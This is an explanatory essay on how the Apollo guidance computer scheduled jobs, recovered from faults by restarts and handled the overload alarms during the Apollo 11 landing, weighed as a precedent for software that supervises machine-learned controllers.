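# The Apollo Flight Software as a Precedent for Supervising Learned Controllers

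## The question and the people behind the Apollo software

The Apollo guidance computer navigated and steered the spacecraft that took astronauts to the Moon. Each landing mission carried two of these computers. One was in the command module, which stayed in lunar orbit and brought the crew home, and the other was in the lunar module, which went down to the surface. On 20 July 1969, during the first landing, the lunar module's computer had more work than it had time to do. It raised five alarms and restarted its software each time, and Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed safely.

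Engineers now use machine-learned controllers in aircraft, satellites and cars, but nobody can fully specify what such a controller should do. One response is to surround the controller with conventional software that engineers can check. Can engineers learn how to do that from the Apollo software, which kept a spacecraft computer working in 1969?

### What a control computer does

A control computer repeats a short cycle of measuring, estimating, deciding and commanding. In *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* (2004), Don Eyles describes the cycle he helped to program. Every two seconds during the descent, the computer read its accelerometers, which counted changes in the craft's velocity since the previous reading. Navigation equations turned those counts into a new estimate of position and velocity, and guidance equations calculated the acceleration needed to reach the target.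 The program then sent commands for the throttle and the craft's orientation, and updated the crew's display.

The throttle step, which Eyles programmed himself, shows what a written controller looks like. Leaving aside a correction for the engine's delay in responding, the rule was:

change in thrust = mass × (acceleration wanted − acceleration measured)

Each term had a physical meaning, and a programmer who doubted the result could go to the line that produced it. The whole program fit in one printed listing, typically six inches thick.

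A learned controller can occupy the same place in the same cycle, but its behaviour comes from training on data or simulation rather than from rules an engineer wrote. It is usually a neural network, a program that multiplies the incoming measurements by a large set of stored numbers, combines the results and passes them through further layers of the same kind to produce a command. In one common form of training, a second program runs the network through many simulated flights, scores each outcome and adjusts the stored numbers to improve the score. Engineers choose the scoring method, the simulated conditions and the size of the network, but training sets the stored numbers. Reading those numbers would be little help in finding a fault, because no single number represents the mass of the craft or the delay of its engine.

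### Specifying, checking and supervising

A specification states what a component must do, precisely enough for someone to check the component's behaviour against it. Verification means showing, by proof, analysis or testing, that the component meets the specification. Both can go wrong with written code. The interface document for the lunar module's descent engine gave a lag of 0.3 seconds between a throttle command and the engine's response. Eyles tested his routine in a simulation that used this figure, so his tests depended on its accuracy. In the final phases of the Apollo 11 and Apollo 12 landings, however, the thrust swung by roughly 25 per cent from peak to peak. Eyles attributes the problem to erroneous data and to a control rule that was only marginally stable.

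With a learned controller, the difficulty starts earlier, with the specification. Engineers often train a controller because they cannot fully specify what it should do. No one has a complete statement of good driving for every street, for example. But engineers can usually specify some requirements, such as an aircraft's minimum height above the ground, and the argument for supervision depends on those.

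A supervisor is conventional software that watches another controller and can limit, replace or restart it. Within the supervisor, the monitor decides whether something has gone wrong or is about to. If so, the system switches to a fallback, an action or state reserved for when normal operation can no longer be trusted. The fallback may be a stop at the roadside or a simpler backup controller that is already trusted. In this approach, called runtime assurance, engineers keep the system safe by checking it while it runs instead of proving the main controller safe beforehand.

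Suppose, as a simplified example, that a learned controller lets an aircraft sink at 50 metres per second, and that the backup controller can reduce the sink rate by 10 metres per second every second. Levelling out then takes five seconds and uses 125 metres of height. If switching controllers takes one more second, the aircraft loses another 50 metres, so the monitor must act at 175 metres or above. This calculation requires a correct altitude, a good model of the aircraft and a backup that performs as expected. The method is attractive because it doesn't require knowing the numbers inside the neural network. A broken altimeter could give a wrong altitude to both the learned controller and the monitor. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats both a component and the layer meant to catch its failure. The designer can add a safety margin to the 175 metres, but a larger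 margin brings more false alarms, where the monitor intervenes although the controller was behaving safely.

The lunar module had rough equivalents of most of these parts. One routine shut down the engine if the thrust appeared too low, a separate and much smaller computer stood by as a backup, and the astronauts could take over the steering. The astronauts were also humans in the loop, meaning people who make decisions a system needs while it is running, or who can overrule it during that time.

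### Two meanings of "precedent"

A precedent can be a historical ancestor or an instructive example, and each needs different evidence. Apollo is an ancestor of today's supervisors if later engineers took the idea from it, which citations, shared staff or borrowed designs would show. It is an instructive example if its software survived for reasons that would also apply to a learned controller, even if nobody who builds supervisors has studied it.

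Eyles gives some support for the first meaning. He wrote in 2004 that the Apollo method of sharing one computer among many programs by priority was still the state of the art for spacecraft. But engineers can arrive at the same good design independently, and deciding which program runs next is a narrower job than judging whether a program's commands are safe. A claim of ancestry also requires knowing who designed what, and the published accounts differ considerably on this.

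### Who built the software

The Instrumentation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), later renamed the Draper Laboratory, designed and programmed the guidance system under contract to NASA. Software was almost an afterthought at first, and Eyles recalls the prevailing view as "Hal will take care of it". The software eventually took scores of people to write, with hundreds more in support.

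In the mid-1960s, J. Halcombe "Hal" Laning designed the executive, the part of the system software that decided which program ran next, and the Waitlist, which started short pieces of work at set times. Eyles writes that Laning had no examples to guide him. Margaret Hamilton, the best known of the Apollo programmers, does not claim credit for this part of the system. In *The Apollo On-Board Flight Software*, Hamilton (2019) attributes the computer and its operating system to "the hardware people", without naming Laning.

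Popular accounts have since credited Laning with more of the work. According to Discover's *Hal Laning*, which draws on books by David Mindell and Frank O'Brien and on interviews with Draper engineers, he also wrote the Interpreter, the software that made vector and matrix calculations practical on a small machine. Eyles credits Charles Muntz with the Interpreter. Eyles is the more reliable source here because he worked on the program, while the Discover article reverses the meanings of the two alarm codes from the landing and is based on a script that Draper approved.

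Before Apollo, Hamilton took a mathematics degree in 1958 and then wrote weather-prediction programs at MIT for the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. Dag Spicer writes in *2017 CHM Fellow Margaret Hamilton* (2017) that she worked from 1961 to 1963 on SAGE, the American air defence computer network, where lights and bells announced every crash and people came running to see whose program had caused it. Spicer says she joined the Instrumentation Laboratory in the summer of 1968, which must be too late. ABC News' *Margaret Hamilton, who led a software team for NASA's Apollo program* (2026), an Associated Press obituary, gives the mid-1960s, and Hamilton remembered arguing at the laboratory about the design of the crew's displays in about 1966.

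Hamilton first worked on software for uncrewed flights. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Margaret Hamilton* (2017), she recalls being given the routine for an aborted mission because she was a beginner and her colleagues were sure the computer would never need it. She named it "ForgetIt". When the mission aborted, the computer ran her routine, and she suddenly became the expert everyone consulted. She moved on to the systems software that both spacecraft shared, then also took on the command module's program. Around the time of Apollo 8 in December 1968, she took charge of all the onboard flight software.

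She also says she wrote the priority displays herself, which interrupted the crew's normal display with an alarm, and she thanks the hardware team and the mission planners in Houston for the changes that made them possible. No one seems to dispute her authorship. The priority displays' part in the first landing is less clear because, according to Eyles, Aldrin had to key in a request before the alarm code appeared.

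Jim Kernan was the "rope mother" of Luminary, the lunar module's program, at least through Apollo 11, according to Mike Stewart, who led the restoration of an Apollo guidance computer and helps run the Virtual AGC archive of Apollo software. A rope mother looked after the code for one spacecraft and checked everything that others submitted. The name came from the woven-wire memory that held the finished program. Allan Klumpp designed the landing guidance equations, building on work by George Cherry. The online library ibiblio lists a Luminary memorandum by Cherry, dated 29 November 1967, on the program's execution time during the landing, some twenty months before time ran short on Apollo 11. Another ibiblio list shows that early in 1969 he asked for changes to the landing equations to allow for lags in computation and throttle. Steve Copps was contributing to the Luminary memoranda by mid-November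 1967, though his share of the design is harder to establish. Eyles wrote the throttle routine and, with colleagues, the routine that controlled engine ignition.

### Where the credit is in dispute

The main disagreement about Hamilton is when she took charge of the lunar module's software. The firmest evidence is the sign-off page of Colossus, the command module program for Apollo 11, which volunteers transcribed for ibiblio's *Source Code*. Hamilton submitted the program on 28 March 1969 as "Colossus programming leader", and six managers approved it. The page confirms her command module role but doesn't show whether she also held a wider post, and the lunar module program in *Source Code* has no sign-off names on its title page.

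Stewart says Hamilton was promoted to head of the software division after the command module job, and cites an organisation chart for the positions at the time of Apollo 11. Kernan's post does not settle the matter, since Hamilton writes that rope mothers reported to the leader of the whole team. The caption to an Associated Press photograph of 25 November 1969 describes her as head of the group that programmed the Apollo 12 landing. It is therefore reasonable to accept that she was in charge of both programs by late 1969. For the months before Apollo 11, her recollection conflicts with Stewart's reading of the chart.

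Other accounts credit Hamilton with more than she claimed. Physics Today's *Margaret Hamilton* (2016) says she was in charge of the navigation and landing guidance software from 1965, but by her own account she was still working her way up then. A photo caption in an MIT obituary, *Margaret Hamilton, computing pioneer who led software development for the Apollo program* (Liberty, 2026), says she led more than 400 people. Hamilton said her own group had about 100 people, and another 300 to 400 "guests" from elsewhere submitted code for her group to check and take over. Scientific American calls her one of the people responsible for the features that made the landing possible, which is closer to the evidence.

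The restart software matters most for the comparison with modern supervisors, and three parties have a claim to it. Discover presents it as Laning's safeguard against a program stuck in a loop. Hamilton lists restarts among the recovery programs that her systems software group designed and developed. Eyles remembers that, about a year before Apollo 11, he and his fellow programmers were asked to write the landing software so that the computer could go off and on again without interrupting a manoeuvre. The claims may well be compatible, because several groups could each have built a necessary part. A restart needs a central mechanism that clears the computer's work and begins again, and every important program must save points from which it can resume.

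The sources disagree more sharply about what the designers intended. In a 1971 letter that Spicer quotes, Hamilton wrote that the software detected the overload, eliminated lower-priority tasks and kept those needed for landing. Stewart denies that anyone designed it to shed low-priority work, and notes that the landing guidance itself had the lowest priority. Eyles also gives the guidance the lowest priority, and describes the relief from overload as a by-product of protection against hardware faults. Stewart and Eyles are more convincing here because they explain the result from the priorities the programs actually had. Hamilton's statement that no software errors were known to have occurred in flight holds for the throttle oscillations only if one blames the engine data and not the routine that used them.

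Hamilton's lesson from Apollo was more about preventing errors than recovering from them. After the crewed missions, she had her group classify the errors that testers and reviewers had found before flight. She recalled that 73 per cent were interface errors, in which parts of the system did not fit together. She spent much of her later career, at Higher Order Software from 1976 and at Hamilton Technologies from 1986, working on a formal language for defining systems so that such errors could not arise. She called this approach development "before the fact". It starts from a consistent and logically complete definition of the system, which the builders of a learned controller usually lack.

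## How the Apollo executive scheduled work and recovered from faults

Hamilton's later work aimed to keep errors out of a system, but the Apollo programmers also had to plan for errors that got in, on a computer with little speed or memory. The guidance computer's one processor took about 23 microseconds to add two numbers. Its fixed memory held 36,864 words of program that nobody could change after manufacture, and its erasable memory held about 2,000 words for everything that changed in flight. Each word had 15 bits of information and one bit for detecting errors. In the lunar module, the processor had to navigate, steer, adjust the throttle, read the radar and respond to the keyboard, often during the same few seconds.

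### Sharing one processor

Laning's executive let programmers divide the work into jobs of any length. Each job had a priority number, and the executive ran whichever waiting job had the highest. This avoided the problems of the more obvious design, which Eyles calls a "boxcar" executive and which gives each activity a fixed slot in a repeating cycle. Programmers using a boxcar executive must cut every calculation into pieces that fit the slots, and cut them again whenever one calculation grows. The system then fails in operation as soon as any piece overruns. With Laning's executive, nobody could predict exactly which job would be running at a given moment, but Eyles judges that programmers could understand and verify the system well enough for it to improve reliability overall.

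A job that stops halfway needs somewhere to keep its intermediate results, so the executive gave each new job a "core set", a block of 12 erasable words that the job held until it finished. Jobs that calculated with vectors and matrices also needed a "vector accumulator" (VAC) area of 43 words. The lunar module's computer had eight core sets and five VAC areas, so it could hold at most eight unfinished jobs, and no more than five could be doing vector work. Together they took up 311 words, about 15 per cent of the erasable memory, so adding more would have taken scarce memory from other uses.

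George Cherry, by then director of the Luminary project, listed the landing jobs and their priorities for NASA in the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory's *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (1969). The longest job, SERVICER, did the calculations of the two-second descent cycle and had priority 20. A short job that read the landing radar's range measurement had priority 32. Suppose that SERVICER was in the middle of a vector calculation when a radar reading fell due:

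1. The executive gave the radar job a core set, and a register named NEW JOB showed that a job of higher priority was waiting.
2. SERVICER reached one of the points at which it had to check NEW JOB. It gave up the processor there and left its results in its core set and VAC area.
3. The radar job ran for about a millisecond, then slept for about 80 milliseconds while the computer sent timing pulses to the radar. SERVICER continued in the meantime.
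4. The radar job woke, took the processor for another millisecond or so and released its core set. SERVICER resumed from the point where it had stopped.

When no other job was waiting, the executive ran DUMMY JOB, an idle loop that checked for new jobs. Jobs had to cooperate, because one that never checked NEW JOB would never yield to another.

### Timed tasks and interrupts

Some work, such as shutting off a steering jet at the right moment, could not wait for a running job to reach its next check. The hardware handled this work through interrupts, signals that made the processor finish its current instruction, save its place and jump to a set address. Johnson and Giller (1971), in *MIT's Role in Project Apollo*, count eleven of these program interrupts. Some came from outside events, such as a key press, and others from timers in the computer. The code that ran in response, called a task,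 had to be quick because any other program interrupt had to wait until it ended.

The Waitlist scheduled tasks that were due at a set time. It kept them in order, recorded the intervals between them and set a timer for the next one. The timer counted in hundredths of a second and could cover at most 162.5 seconds. For longer delays, up to 745 hours, a routine called LONGCALL used the Waitlist repeatedly.

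Programmers often paired a task with a job. During the descent, a task named READACCS read the accelerometers at an exact time, scheduled the job SERVICER through the executive, set the Waitlist to run READACCS again two seconds later, and ended. This kept the measurements on time while SERVICER's long calculation shared the processor with other jobs. But READACCS ran again even if the previous SERVICER job had not finished. If SERVICER kept overrunning, unfinished copies would accumulate, each holding a core set and a VAC area, as they did on Apollo 11.

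### Six fault detectors

Edward Copps (1968), in *Recovery from Transient Failures of the Apollo Guidance Computer*, explained why the laboratory expected the computer to fail occasionally. (He is not the Steve Copps who contributed to the Luminary memoranda.) The computer transferred nearly 100,000 words a second. If one transfer in 100 billion went wrong, a good rate for the time, an error would occur about every 280 hours. External disturbances, such as a brief loss of power, had been much more common in practice. Either kind of fault could pass in an instant, leaving the computer working but at the wrong place in its program.

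Six hardware circuits checked for such faults. One used the parity bit, an extra bit in each word that the computer set to make the number of ones odd. A single wrong bit would make the number even and reveal the error.

| Detector | What triggered it | Chance of recovery, according to Copps |
|---|---|---|
| Parity failure | A word read from memory had an even number of ones | Very good for fixed memory, far lower for erasable memory |
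| Night Watchman | Programs went too long without checking NEW JOB | Poor |
| TC Trap | An instruction kept transferring control to itself | Poor |
| Voltage Fail | One of the computer's power levels dropped out | Good |
| Oscillator Fail | The timing oscillator stopped | No separate estimate |
| Rupt Lock | The computer spent too long in an interrupt, or too long without one | No separate estimate |

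A restart was more likely to succeed after a parity failure in fixed memory than after one in erasable memory, because it depended on erasable memory being intact. A bad reading from fixed memory did no damage, and the parity circuit caught it immediately. Reading a word from erasable memory wiped it, so the hardware had to write it back. After a parity failure, the hardware wrote back the faulty word with a new parity bit that matched it, so the next check would not detect the error.

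The Night Watchman and TC Trap triggered only after a program had been stuck for some time. By then, the original failure probably lay many instructions in the past, and the program could have overwritten much of the erasable memory. A loss of power was easier to survive because capacitors kept the circuits running until the current memory cycle was complete. The laboratory had deliberately cut the power in tests, and the computer had recovered. Copps conceded that simpler hardware could have handled the two most curable faults, by rereading the fixed memory or by saving the contents of the registers during a power dip.

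The designers of these circuits had to know the proper voltages, how often a healthy program checked NEW JOB and how long an interrupt should last, but very little about the mission. None of the circuits checked whether a steering command was safe. A detector like the Night Watchman could therefore catch a neural network that had stopped responding, but a controller that ran on time and flew the craft into a crater wall would have passed all six checks.

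### What happened in a restart

When a detector tripped, the hardware triggered a restart, which forced the processor to a fixed address and cleared every output channel. A restart was the only interrupt that could break into another, and it never returned control to the program it had stopped. Clearing the channels put the outputs in a known state, but it also removed the commands to the steering jets, the engine and its gimbals, and the signals to the displays and warning lights. If the engine was running, its "on" signal had to be restored quickly.

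The restart software then emptied the queues of the executive and the Waitlist. It started the clocks, blanked the display except for the restart light and initialised the autopilot. It also checked whether the engine should be running and set the engine signal to match. The computer was then working again, but with no work scheduled.

The software used saved pointers to recover the work in progress. Programmers had sorted the activities that needed protection into five restart groups, each with its own pointer because the activities advanced at their own pace. Jobs or tasks that could run at the same time had to be in different groups. Johnson and Giller give examples from later software, which had six groups: one might cover the navigation cycle in powered flight, another the events leading up to engine ignition, and another the display of the time. As a program passed each restart point,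 it moved its group's pointer to a new table entry, which identified the job or task to set up again and where it should begin.

A damaged pointer could send the computer to the wrong part of a program, so the software stored each pointer twice. In the version that Johnson and Giller describe, the second copy had every 0 changed to 1 and every 1 to 0. If the two copies of any pointer were inconsistent, the software abandoned the restart and ran FRESH START, which set up the whole guidance system again and left it idling. The software still checked whether the engine should stay on.

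A restart could also trigger another restart. If the fault was still there when the program ran again, the computer could enter a loop so tight that the keyboard program never ran. Switching the computer off might not break the loop. To give the crew a way out, the programmers made the restart software check whether someone was holding down two particular keys together before it tried to resume any work. If so, it went to FRESH START. This escape depended on a person recognising the problem and knowing the remedy.

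### Why a saved point prevents double counting

A program that resumes from a pointer repeats whatever it did after it last moved the pointer. Repeating some instructions is harmful. Eyles gives a simple harmful case, an instruction that adds one to a stored number X. Suppose X is 7. The program reads it, adds one and stores 8. If a restart then sends the program back to the start of this step, it reads 8 and stores 9, counting the same event twice.

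The remedy was to split the step in two and save a restart point, which Eyles calls a waypoint, in the middle:

```
NEW_X = X + 1
register waypoint
X = NEW_X
```

If the fault comes before the program registers the waypoint, X is still 7. The program goes back to an earlier point and calculates NEW_X as 8 again. If the fault comes afterwards, the program resumes at the last line and copies 8 into X. It can repeat that line any number of times with the same result. During the landing, X might be part of the craft's velocity, and if the computer counted a velocity change twice, it would steer using a false estimate.

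The programmers tested this protection by forcing restarts. The laboratory's simulator had a button that restarted a real guidance computer, and Eyles and his colleagues sometimes pressed it at random to look for mistakes. Eyles says that once the protection worked, operation always continued seamlessly. Copps was more cautious about such tests, because a forced restart involves no malfunction that could damage memory first, and because testers in 1968 could not yet place a restart between two chosen instructions.

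Copps also described plans for a "Restart Analyzer" that would check the rule automatically during a simulation. It would tag every memory location whose contents a program used and report an error if the program then changed a tagged location. Adding one to X directly would break the rule, because the program reads X and then overwrites it. Eyles's version puts the waypoint between those two steps. One obstacle to the plan was that nobody had yet stated a complete set of conditions that would guarantee a safe restart. Mistakes did get through, including one described in a June 1970 anomaly report on the lunar module's program. After a restart, the computer had added to its running total of velocity change twice in one SERVICER cycle.

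### What ran first and what survived

Priority determined which job ran first, while restart protection determined which jobs resumed after a restart emptied the queues. Accounts in which the computer shed its low-priority work confuse the two. SERVICER shared the lowest priority of any landing job, but it resumed after a restart because it was protected. A display that an astronaut had called up to monitor a reading ran at a higher priority but had no protection, so a restart removed it until he asked for it again.

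In Cherry's list of landing jobs, the high priority numbers went to short jobs that needed a quick response, such as reading the radar or interpreting a keystroke. Landing guidance had a low number because its job, SERVICER, was long and would have held up everything else. The list does not support Johnson and Giller's claim that a job's priority indicated its importance and that the most critical calculations came first under heavy load.

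In his MIT Instrumentation Laboratory letter, Cherry considered what the executive should do when a program requested a new job and no core set or VAC area was free. The executive could end the waiting job with the lowest priority and reuse its memory, but ending a job that had no VAC area would not help a new job that needed one. More seriously, the executive might then make decisions that affected the mission. It could end a job that had a low priority but was crucial, and during a landing the obvious candidate was SERVICER. Cherry concluded that the executive should not make the decision to kill a job.

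When the executive ran out of space, it called a routine named BAILOUT, which raised an alarm and triggered a software restart. The restart cleared every job, then brought back only the work listed in the restart tables. People had therefore decided before the flight which work was essential. Cherry called this "a two-edged sword" because a programmer might forget to list something crucial.

Copps had described this use of restarts in August 1968, eleven months before the first landing. Astronauts could run auxiliary programs called extended verbs alongside the main program. Copps wrote that if an extended verb was partly to blame for an overload, a restart would solve the problem, because extended verbs were designed not to resume after a restart. The relief from overload was less of an accident than Eyles's account suggests. Hamilton was right in her 1971 letter that the software could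 drop some work and keep what the landing needed, although restart protection, not priority, determined what was kept.

The programmers also used restarts for routine work. During a rendezvous, the crew might want to stop the program that calculated the next manoeuvre while navigation continued. The executive kept no record of which program a job belonged to once the job had started, so it could not easily pick out the jobs to stop. Instead, the programmers had the software clear all the jobs and restart only the groups that should continue.

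When a problem would probably recur, a routine named POODOO abandoned the program instead of running it again, and asked the crew to choose another. For example, if a program tried to take the square root of a negative number because someone had loaded bad data, rerunning it would give the same result. A learned controller's neural network will likewise normally give the same command when it receives the same measurements, so restarting it would not correct a dangerous command, and the supervisor would need some other fallback.

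### What restart protection cost

The restart programs occupied 1,048 words of fixed memory and the instructions that moved the pointers took another 334, together just under 4 per cent of the 36,864 words. Restart protection placed heavier demands on people. By Copps's figures, restarts featured in about 40 per cent of program testing and 1 per cent of mission-phase testing. Programmers also had to understand how the whole machine worked before they could protect one small part of it.

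The computer's self-test of erasable memory could itself corrupt data. When the computer was idle, it could run this test, which copied a word to another location, wrote all zeros and then all ones in the original location, and copied the word back. A momentary fault during the copying could destroy the word without the self-test detecting it. Copps thought it best to run the test only before important phases of a mission.

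He had no evidence from flight that the scheme would work. The computer had spent over 25 hours in space without a restart, and he thought the whole Apollo programme might pass without one. If the restart light did come on, he advised the crew to reload the erasable memory at the first convenient moment, even if the program seemed to be running well. Depending on the circumstances, it might be better to use backup equipment until they could trust the computer again. He weighed the costs of the scheme against the possibility that one successful recovery would save a mission.

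### The gyro-lock defect

Henry Garner's *A bug on the dark side of the Moon* (April 2026) describes a defect that his software company, JUXT, found in the Apollo code with the help of Anthropic's AI model Claude. The team used Claude and a specification language called Allium to turn 130,000 lines of the code into 12,500 lines of specification.

The defect concerned the gyroscopes that the computer used to determine which way the spacecraft was pointing. Their platform drifted slowly, and the computer corrected it by sending pulses to turn the gyroscopes slightly. Before each correction, a program reserved the gyroscopes by storing a value in a location named LGYRO, which it set back to zero when it finished. But if someone "caged" the platform during the correction, locking it in place to protect it, the program left through a different exit that did not reset LGYRO, so the gyroscopes stayed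 reserved. That exit lacked two instructions, one to load a zero and one to store it.

The specification exposed this by recording when a program reserved the gyroscopes. Every route through the code from that point should eventually release them, so Claude traced the routes and found one that did not. A person who read only the faulty exit could easily have missed the problem, because the exit correctly released everything it was designed to handle.

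Garner announced the discovery on the forum Hacker News in *We found an undocumented bug in the Apollo 11 guidance computer code* (henrygarner, 2026). Stewart replied that the defect was real but that the laboratory had documented it. The laboratory's testers had found the defect in 1970, and the program notes for Apollo 14 included recovery instructions for the crew. The programmers corrected the code before Apollo 15. Their correction went further than Garner's two instructions by also waking any jobs waiting for the gyroscopes.

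Garner had also imagined Michael Collins, alone behind the Moon in the command module, trying to realign the platform with a computer that accepted his commands and did nothing. Stewart pointed out that this could not have happened, because starting the alignment program would have reset LGYRO. In the rare cases where the lock did persist, jobs waiting for the gyroscopes would have piled up until the executive ran out of core sets and raised an alarm, exposing a fault that none of the six hardware detectors checked for. Garner corrected the article the next day and acknowledged that the scenario could not have happened as written.

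Another reader of the henrygarner thread ran JUXT's published script for reproducing the defect and found that its last stage only printed the expected deadlock without testing for it. The reader submitted a replacement that tested for the deadlock on an emulated Apollo computer.

Claude and the JUXT team found an inconsistency in the code but misjudged its consequences because they overlooked a reset elsewhere in the program. Stewart could correct them by pointing to the routine that performed the reset. Engineers could check the conventional software around a learned controller in the same way, because its locks and exits can also be identified by name and address.

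## The computer overload during the Apollo 11 landing

Flight evidence for the restart scheme, which Copps had lacked, came on 20 July 1969. Armstrong and Aldrin started their descent engine about 50,000 feet (15 kilometres) above the Moon, and in the next ten minutes the computer ran out of storage for new jobs five times. Cherry listed the time of each shortage in the letter he sent to NASA from the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory fifteen days after the landing.

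| Seconds after ignition | Alarm code | Storage that ran out | Phase of the descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 316 | 1202 | Core sets | Braking |
| 356 | 1202 | Core sets | Braking |
| 552 | 1201 | VAC areas | Approach |
| 578 | 1202 | Core sets | Approach |
| 594 | 1202 | Core sets | Approach |

In the braking phase, program P63 used the engine to slow the craft from orbital speed. P64 took over for the approach phase at about 7,400 feet. It tilted the craft forward so Armstrong could see where he was going, and it let him choose a different landing site. The restarts ended the overload in the braking phase but only temporarily reduced it in the approach phase.

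### The radar interface

The overload came from the rendezvous radar system, which the lunar module carried for finding the command module after leaving the Moon and did not need for landing. The radar's antenna turned about two axes, and a sensor on each axis, called a resolver, gave the angle as alternating voltages. A coupling data unit compared these voltages with a reference voltage and sent the computer a pulse for every small change in angle. Each pulse made the processor pause for one memory cycle to raise or lower a counter by one.

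The radar's mode switch had three positions. In the position marked LGC, for "LM guidance computer", the computer controlled the radar. In the other two, AUTO and SLEW, the resolvers drew their power from a separate assembly supplied by Grumman, which built the lunar module. Both power supplies alternated 800 times a second, but one could lag behind the other by any fraction of a cycle, depending on exactly when the computer sent its first synchronising signal. According to Eyles, the trouble was worst when the lag was near a quarter or three quarters of a cycle. The resolver voltages then matched no possible angle, and the coupling units searched for one by counting up and down almost constantly at their top speed of 6,400 pulses a second. This happened even if the radar was off.

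Cherry worked out the cost for the two axes together:

2 × 6,400 pulses per second × 11.72 microseconds = 0.15 seconds lost in every second

The computer therefore lost up to 15 per cent of its time, though probably a little less. Tillman (1969), in *Simulating the RR-CDU Interface*, described how he and his colleagues at Grumman reproduced the fault in their laboratory by connecting a resolver tester to the coupling units. The counters swung back and forth over about 13 degrees and slowed at each reversal, which reduced the loss to about 13 per cent.

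The crew set the radar switch as instructed, although Hamilton wrote that the overload resulted from the switch "having been left in the wrong position". Cherry confirmed that their checklist told them to set it to AUTO just before they selected P63. According to *The First Lunar Landing* (Jones, 1995), an annotated transcript of the radio and cabin recordings, Armstrong moved the switch to SLEW about two and a half minutes after ignition. This made no difference because the fault could occur in either position.

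Eyles once called the problem a checklist error, but he later withdrew the description because neither AUTO nor SLEW should have caused any harm. He thinks the crew had the radar on to keep it warm in case they had to abort, and chose one of those settings to stop the antenna from moving. He blames the document that defined the electrical interface between the guidance system and Grumman's assembly, which required the two supplies to be "frequency locked" but not in phase. Engineers had noticed and documented the problem at the launch site while testing LM-1, the first lunar module to fly, but nobody corrected it.

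More recent work casts some doubt on the role of phase. Stewart points out that one supply provided 28 volts and the other 15, and reports that initial tests on surviving Apollo hardware suggest the voltage difference contributed more to the Apollo 11 fault than the phase difference did. Cherry had mentioned the 15-volt supply in 1969 but attributed the pulses to the random phase. If Stewart's result holds up, a phase requirement in the interface document might not have prevented the alarms.

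### From lost time to full storage

The programmers had allowed for some computer time to be lost to unknown causes. They called this loss TLOSS, simulated it, and adjusted the landing program until it could tolerate a loss of about 10 per cent with one of the astronauts' monitoring displays running. A larger margin would have required a longer guidance cycle, or faster code that occupied more memory. The 10 per cent margin came to 0.2 seconds in each two-second cycle, but the radar pulses took between 0.26 and 0.3 seconds.

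The actual margin changed during the descent as the computer took on more work. Subtracting the two estimates of the loss from the margins that Eyles gives shows when the computer should have run short:

| Part of the descent | Spare time | After a 13% loss | After a 15% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, before the landing radar found the surface | Over 15% | Over 2% spare | Barely enough |
| Braking, with landing radar data | About 13% | About even | About 2% short |
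| Braking, with radar data and a monitoring display | 10% or less | At least 3% short | At least 5% short |
| Approach | Under 10% | More than 3% short | More than 5% short |

The lower estimate fits the flight better. After the second alarm, the computer handled landing radar data for more than two minutes of the braking phase without another alarm. With a 15 per cent loss, it would have been slightly short of processing time throughout.

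A monitoring display added enough work to overload the computer. The landing radar had just locked onto the surface, and its altitude reading was about 2,900 feet lower than the computer's own estimate. Before the computer could use the radar data to correct its estimate, the crew and Mission Control had to agree that the difference was reasonable. Aldrin keyed in Verb 16 Noun 68 to display the difference, and the first alarm came 12 seconds later. (A "verb" specified what the computer should do, and a "noun" identified the data.)

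Those 12 seconds were long enough for six guidance cycles. SERVICER, the long navigation and guidance job, got the processor time other jobs left over, and it could no longer finish before READACCS scheduled the next copy. After several cycles, the unfinished copies had used up the storage, and the next job request triggered an alarm and a restart.

Cherry deduced this from the number of jobs. Only eight jobs could run during the landing, only three of them used a VAC area, and some of the eight could never run at the same time. The computer therefore had room for one copy of each job, and could run out of room only if it was storing more than one copy of the same job.

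Tillman's simulation supported the deduction. His group ran the Apollo 11 landing program with the false radar signals and recorded which job the program was trying to schedule whenever storage ran out. Each of the seven alarms involved a job that belonged in the landing program. The simulation matched the flight closely but not exactly. In the simulation, Aldrin's display ran for more than 12 seconds without an alarm, and the alarms began only after the pilot had let the radar data into the navigation.

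The simulation also counts against the explanation given by Adler (1998), who had worked beside Eyles on the lunar module's engine programs. Adler recalled in *Apollo 11 Program Alarms* that the computer had filled up with repeated jobs for processing rendezvous radar data, but Cherry's list contains no such job. The pulses did not need one, because the hardware updated the counters directly.

### What each restart removed

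In the braking phase, if the queue held several copies of SERVICER when a restart occurred, the restart software resumed only the latest and discarded the rest, which emptied the storage. The restart also removed Aldrin's display, which had no restart protection. The remaining work then fitted, or very nearly fitted, into the available time.

Aldrin called up the display again half a minute after the first alarm, and the second alarm followed about ten seconds later. He noticed the connection and told Houston, "it appears to come up when we have a 16/68 up". Mission Control offered to watch the altitude difference for him. Later, he asked Houston by radio how soon the approach phase would begin instead of calling up a display. The restart had removed the extra work, but Aldrin's observation and Houston's help were needed to keep it from coming back.

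There was no such remedy in the approach phase. P64 added the calculations that let Armstrong move the landing site, and the essential work alone now took more time than the computer had. Each restart cleared the unfinished copies of SERVICER, but the same work then resumed and filled the storage again. The second alarm of this phase came 26 seconds after the first, and the third came 16 seconds after that, when the craft was at 770 feet and descending at 27 feet per second.

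Tillman thought that even these restarts gave some relief. Each one threw away some partly completed work, so over a longer period the computer ran slightly fewer guidance cycles. He could not say how large an overload this would cure. That depended on how quickly the craft's motion was changing and how well the autopilot coped with late commands.

Armstrong ended the series of alarms when he took over the steering at about 650 feet, although he did so because the computer was taking him towards a large crater surrounded by boulders. He switched the autopilot to a mode that held the craft's attitude (its orientation) unless he moved the hand controller. This relieved the computer of some work. Twelve seconds later he selected P66, in which the computer controlled the rate of descent and he controlled horizontal movement. This reduced the load further, and he landed 2 minutes and 20 seconds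 later without another alarm. He may have been lucky, because in Tillman's simulation a 1202 alarm occurred about a minute after the pilot entered P66.

The popular explanation is that the computer saved the landing by dropping its low-priority work. Some of the people involved have given versions of this explanation. Martin, a former deputy director at the Instrumentation Laboratory, wrote in *Apollo 11* (1994) that the jobs that fell off the queue had the lowest priority and were perhaps as minor as refreshing a display. Spicer quotes a 1971 letter to the magazine *Datamation* in which Hamilton made a similar claim.

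But dropping the work with the lowest priority would have stopped SERVICER, which was guiding the landing, and spared Aldrin's display.

SERVICER handled navigation first in each cycle and the commands and display last, so the later steps were affected when time ran short. Cherry therefore expected the position and velocity estimates to stay accurate, while the commands to the autopilot might be out of date.

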